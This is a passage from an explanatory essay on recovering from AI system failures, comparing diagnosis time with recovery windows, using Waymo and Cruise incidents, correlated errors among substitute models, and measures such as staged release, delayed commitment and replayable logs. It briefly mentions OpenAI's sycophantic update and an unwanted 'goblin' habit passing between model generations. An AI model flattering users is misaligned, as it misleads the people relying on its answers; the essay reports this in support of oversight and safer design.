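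Other operators may not be able to switch a model off while they diagnose it. A city that uses one to dispatch ambulances can't go a week without it unless its dispatchers can still do the job by hand. If they have lost the skill, the city's recovery window is shorter than it was when the model was new, even though the model has not changed.

### Nothing clean to return to

Waymo's recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until just before the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Waymo could in principle have returned to an earlier version, but without knowing the cause of the violations, engineers could not be sure that version was safe. The school year starts around 20 August, so an earlier version with the same weakness might have met few school buses over the summer.

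When a fault passes from one model to its successor, as the goblins did, reverting to the previous version may not remove it. OpenAI could not have got rid of the goblins by going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4, which had them too.

Even a perfect rollback can't undo effects outside the system. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects loan applicants for two months. The bank can restore the earlier model in an hour, but by then some applicants have lost the homes they wanted to buy. The bank can still limit the damage without a diagnosis if it has kept the applications and the earlier model doesn't have the same fault. It can run the applications through the earlier model and have staff review those on which the two models disagree.

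False information can be just as hard to withdraw. After the Cruise crash, the company's press staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. When they wrote the statement, they did not know that the car had dragged her, but they kept giving it out after colleagues had learned this, and several news organisations published it. A faster diagnosis would have helped only if the company had also corrected its earlier statements.

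### Substitutes that make the same mistakes

Switching to another company's AI model may not fix a failure, because different models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

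Weak models probably pulled the vote down, so a well-chosen second model could still help. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so another model had the right answer on about five in six of the questions the best model got wrong. But an operator would need to know which model to trust on each question, and voting did not identify that model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is approximate. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

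*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, as did models with the same developer or base architecture. An operator who replaces a failing model with the best available alternative may therefore choose one that is especially likely to fail in the same way.

The effect on a fallback can be large. If the main model and its substitute each fail on a fraction *p* of tasks, and *r* is the correlation between their failures, then the chance that the substitute fails when the main model has failed is

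*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to the earlier worked example, in which diagnosis alone misses a 24-hour window 94.6 per cent of the time. It assumes each model fails on 10 per cent of tasks.

| Correlation between failures | Chance the substitute also fails | Chance of missing the window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 26% |
| 0.77 | 79% | 75% |

The last row is only an illustration, because the measured 0.77 describes the size of forecasting errors, not outright failures. But it shows why operators should test a substitute on the cases the main model gets wrong rather than rely on the substitute's average accuracy. Here, a simpler method that fails independently on 20 per cent of tasks would be a much better fallback than a second model that fails on 10 per cent.

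### Three systems compared

Three hypothetical systems show how the relation between diagnosis time and failure propagation time can vary. In the first, a hospital uses a model to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a change in the hospital's records system makes some very ill patients score too low. In the second, a company's assistant answers staff questions by searching internal documents, and it starts to retrieve the wrong ones. In the third, a developer trains each new model partly on answers written by the previous one, and an unwanted behavior passes from one model to the next.

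| | Hospital risk score | Document assistant | Chain of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery window | 6 hours for each patient (assumed) | 30 days (assumed) | 120 days (assumed) |
| Detection | 5 days (Bajaj) | 9 days (Paul and Nandy) | 14 days (assumed) |
| Diagnosis | 14 days (assumed) | 5 days (assumed) | 90 to 180 days (OpenAI's goblins) |
| Time to start a fallback | 1 hour (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) | 14 days (assumed) |
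| Detection and diagnosis | 19 days | 14 days | 104 to 194 days |
| Detection and fallback | 5 days and 1 hour | 10 days | 28 days |

The sourced figures are rough too. Bajaj's five days is the median of only four incidents in which a model's behaviour changed, and Paul and Nandy's nine days comes from one company. The range for the goblin case includes months in which OpenAI describes no search. The totals also exclude repair time.

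If a hospital patient's wrong score goes unnoticed for five days, even an instant diagnosis of the fault comes too late for that patient. A fallback can still protect later patients. If one patient a day gets a dangerously low score, five are at risk before anyone notices, and another 14 would be at risk during a 14-day diagnosis. The hospital can protect those 14 by having nurses return to a manual checklist. Slow diagnosis therefore leaves them at risk only if the checklist is unavailable or the nurses have lost the habit of using it.

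The document assistant has time for a full diagnosis. The 30 days are the time before managers use its answers in a decision they can't easily reverse. If they made that decision after 12 days, a diagnosis would come too late, but staff could still switch to an ordinary keyword search in time. With a window of less than nine days, both would come too late unless the company detected the failure sooner. Answers that staff had already copied into other documents would have to be corrected separately.

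Diagnosis matters most in the chain of models, where the recovery window lasts until the developer trains the next model on the affected answers. At the fast end of the range, the developer finds the cause 16 days before the window closes, and at the slow end, 74 days after. As a fallback, the developer can train without the old model's answers, which takes much less time and does not require finding the cause. But the developer has to know which training examples a model wrote and consider the habit serious enough to discard them, and the goblin habit did not seem serious at first.

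### Buying more time

Designers can lengthen the window before anything fails, although each method costs money, speed or performance.

**Staged release** limits how many people a new fault can reach. If OpenAI had first released its sycophantic update to 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, about five million people would have been exposed while staff decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Staged release also delays improvements, and it can miss a fault that users like, as OpenAI's own trial did, or one that is very rare. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, testers need about three times the average amount of use between occurrences. For the fault in Cruise's cars, that would be 30 million to 300 million miles, at least six times the total distance the company's cars had driven.

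**Delayed commitment** keeps an output reversible for a set time. For example, a bank may be able to cancel a payment overnight, or a customer may have two days to undo a deletion. In the earlier worked example, with a median diagnosis time of 120 hours, holding outputs for a week would extend the recovery window from 24 to 192 hours and cut the risk of missing it from 94.6 to 32 per cent. An automatic circuit breaker halts a process that crosses a preset limit, so it can provide a similar delay just when one is needed.

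A sepsis warning that arrives a week late is useless, and on the road even a few seconds' delay can matter. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly after a collision because the public had criticised them for blocking traffic. A pause would have given the remote staff a chance to intervene, but they also need a clear view and enough training to answer correctly, as the January school-bus case shows.

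A developer can roll back if it has kept a version older than the fault. The releases in Waymo's recall span 77 days, so by the end of that period the company would have needed a working version at least 77 days old. For such a version to stay usable, engineers must keep it compatible with current data and tools, repair its security flaws and test it from time to time. A developer that trains models on earlier models' outputs should also keep the training data from before each new model, since an old model is little help in building a clean successor if every available dataset contains the fault.

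Independent substitutes protect against shared errors, but operators have to pay for a second system that may perform worse and sit idle most of the time. A person, a simple rule and a model from another developer offer different degrees of independence, but all three can fail together if they depend on the same faulty sensor or record. Operators can look for such links by giving the main system bad inputs and checking whether the substitute detects them.

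Logs that permit exact replay shorten diagnosis but don't lengthen the recovery window. A useful log includes the full input, the versions of the model and software, any random choices, the documents the system retrieved and the results of every tool it used. These logs take up storage and may hold private information, so operators have to decide who can read them and how long to keep them.

Logs also have to reach the right people. After the Cruise crash, the full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the company's systems did not notify any staff until 6:28 a.m., after the rest of the car's data had been processed. A separate alert for the video could have notified staff more than four hours earlier.

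Engineers can test a repair by replaying the same logs. Cruise reported that, with its new software, the car would have stayed still in the October crash. That is good evidence about one event, but a repair can pass a replay and still fail in a slightly different situation. Waymo went further and tested its software with real school buses in Austin in December 2025. The next month, one of its cars drove past a bus after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer, a failure that testing the software alone would not have revealed.
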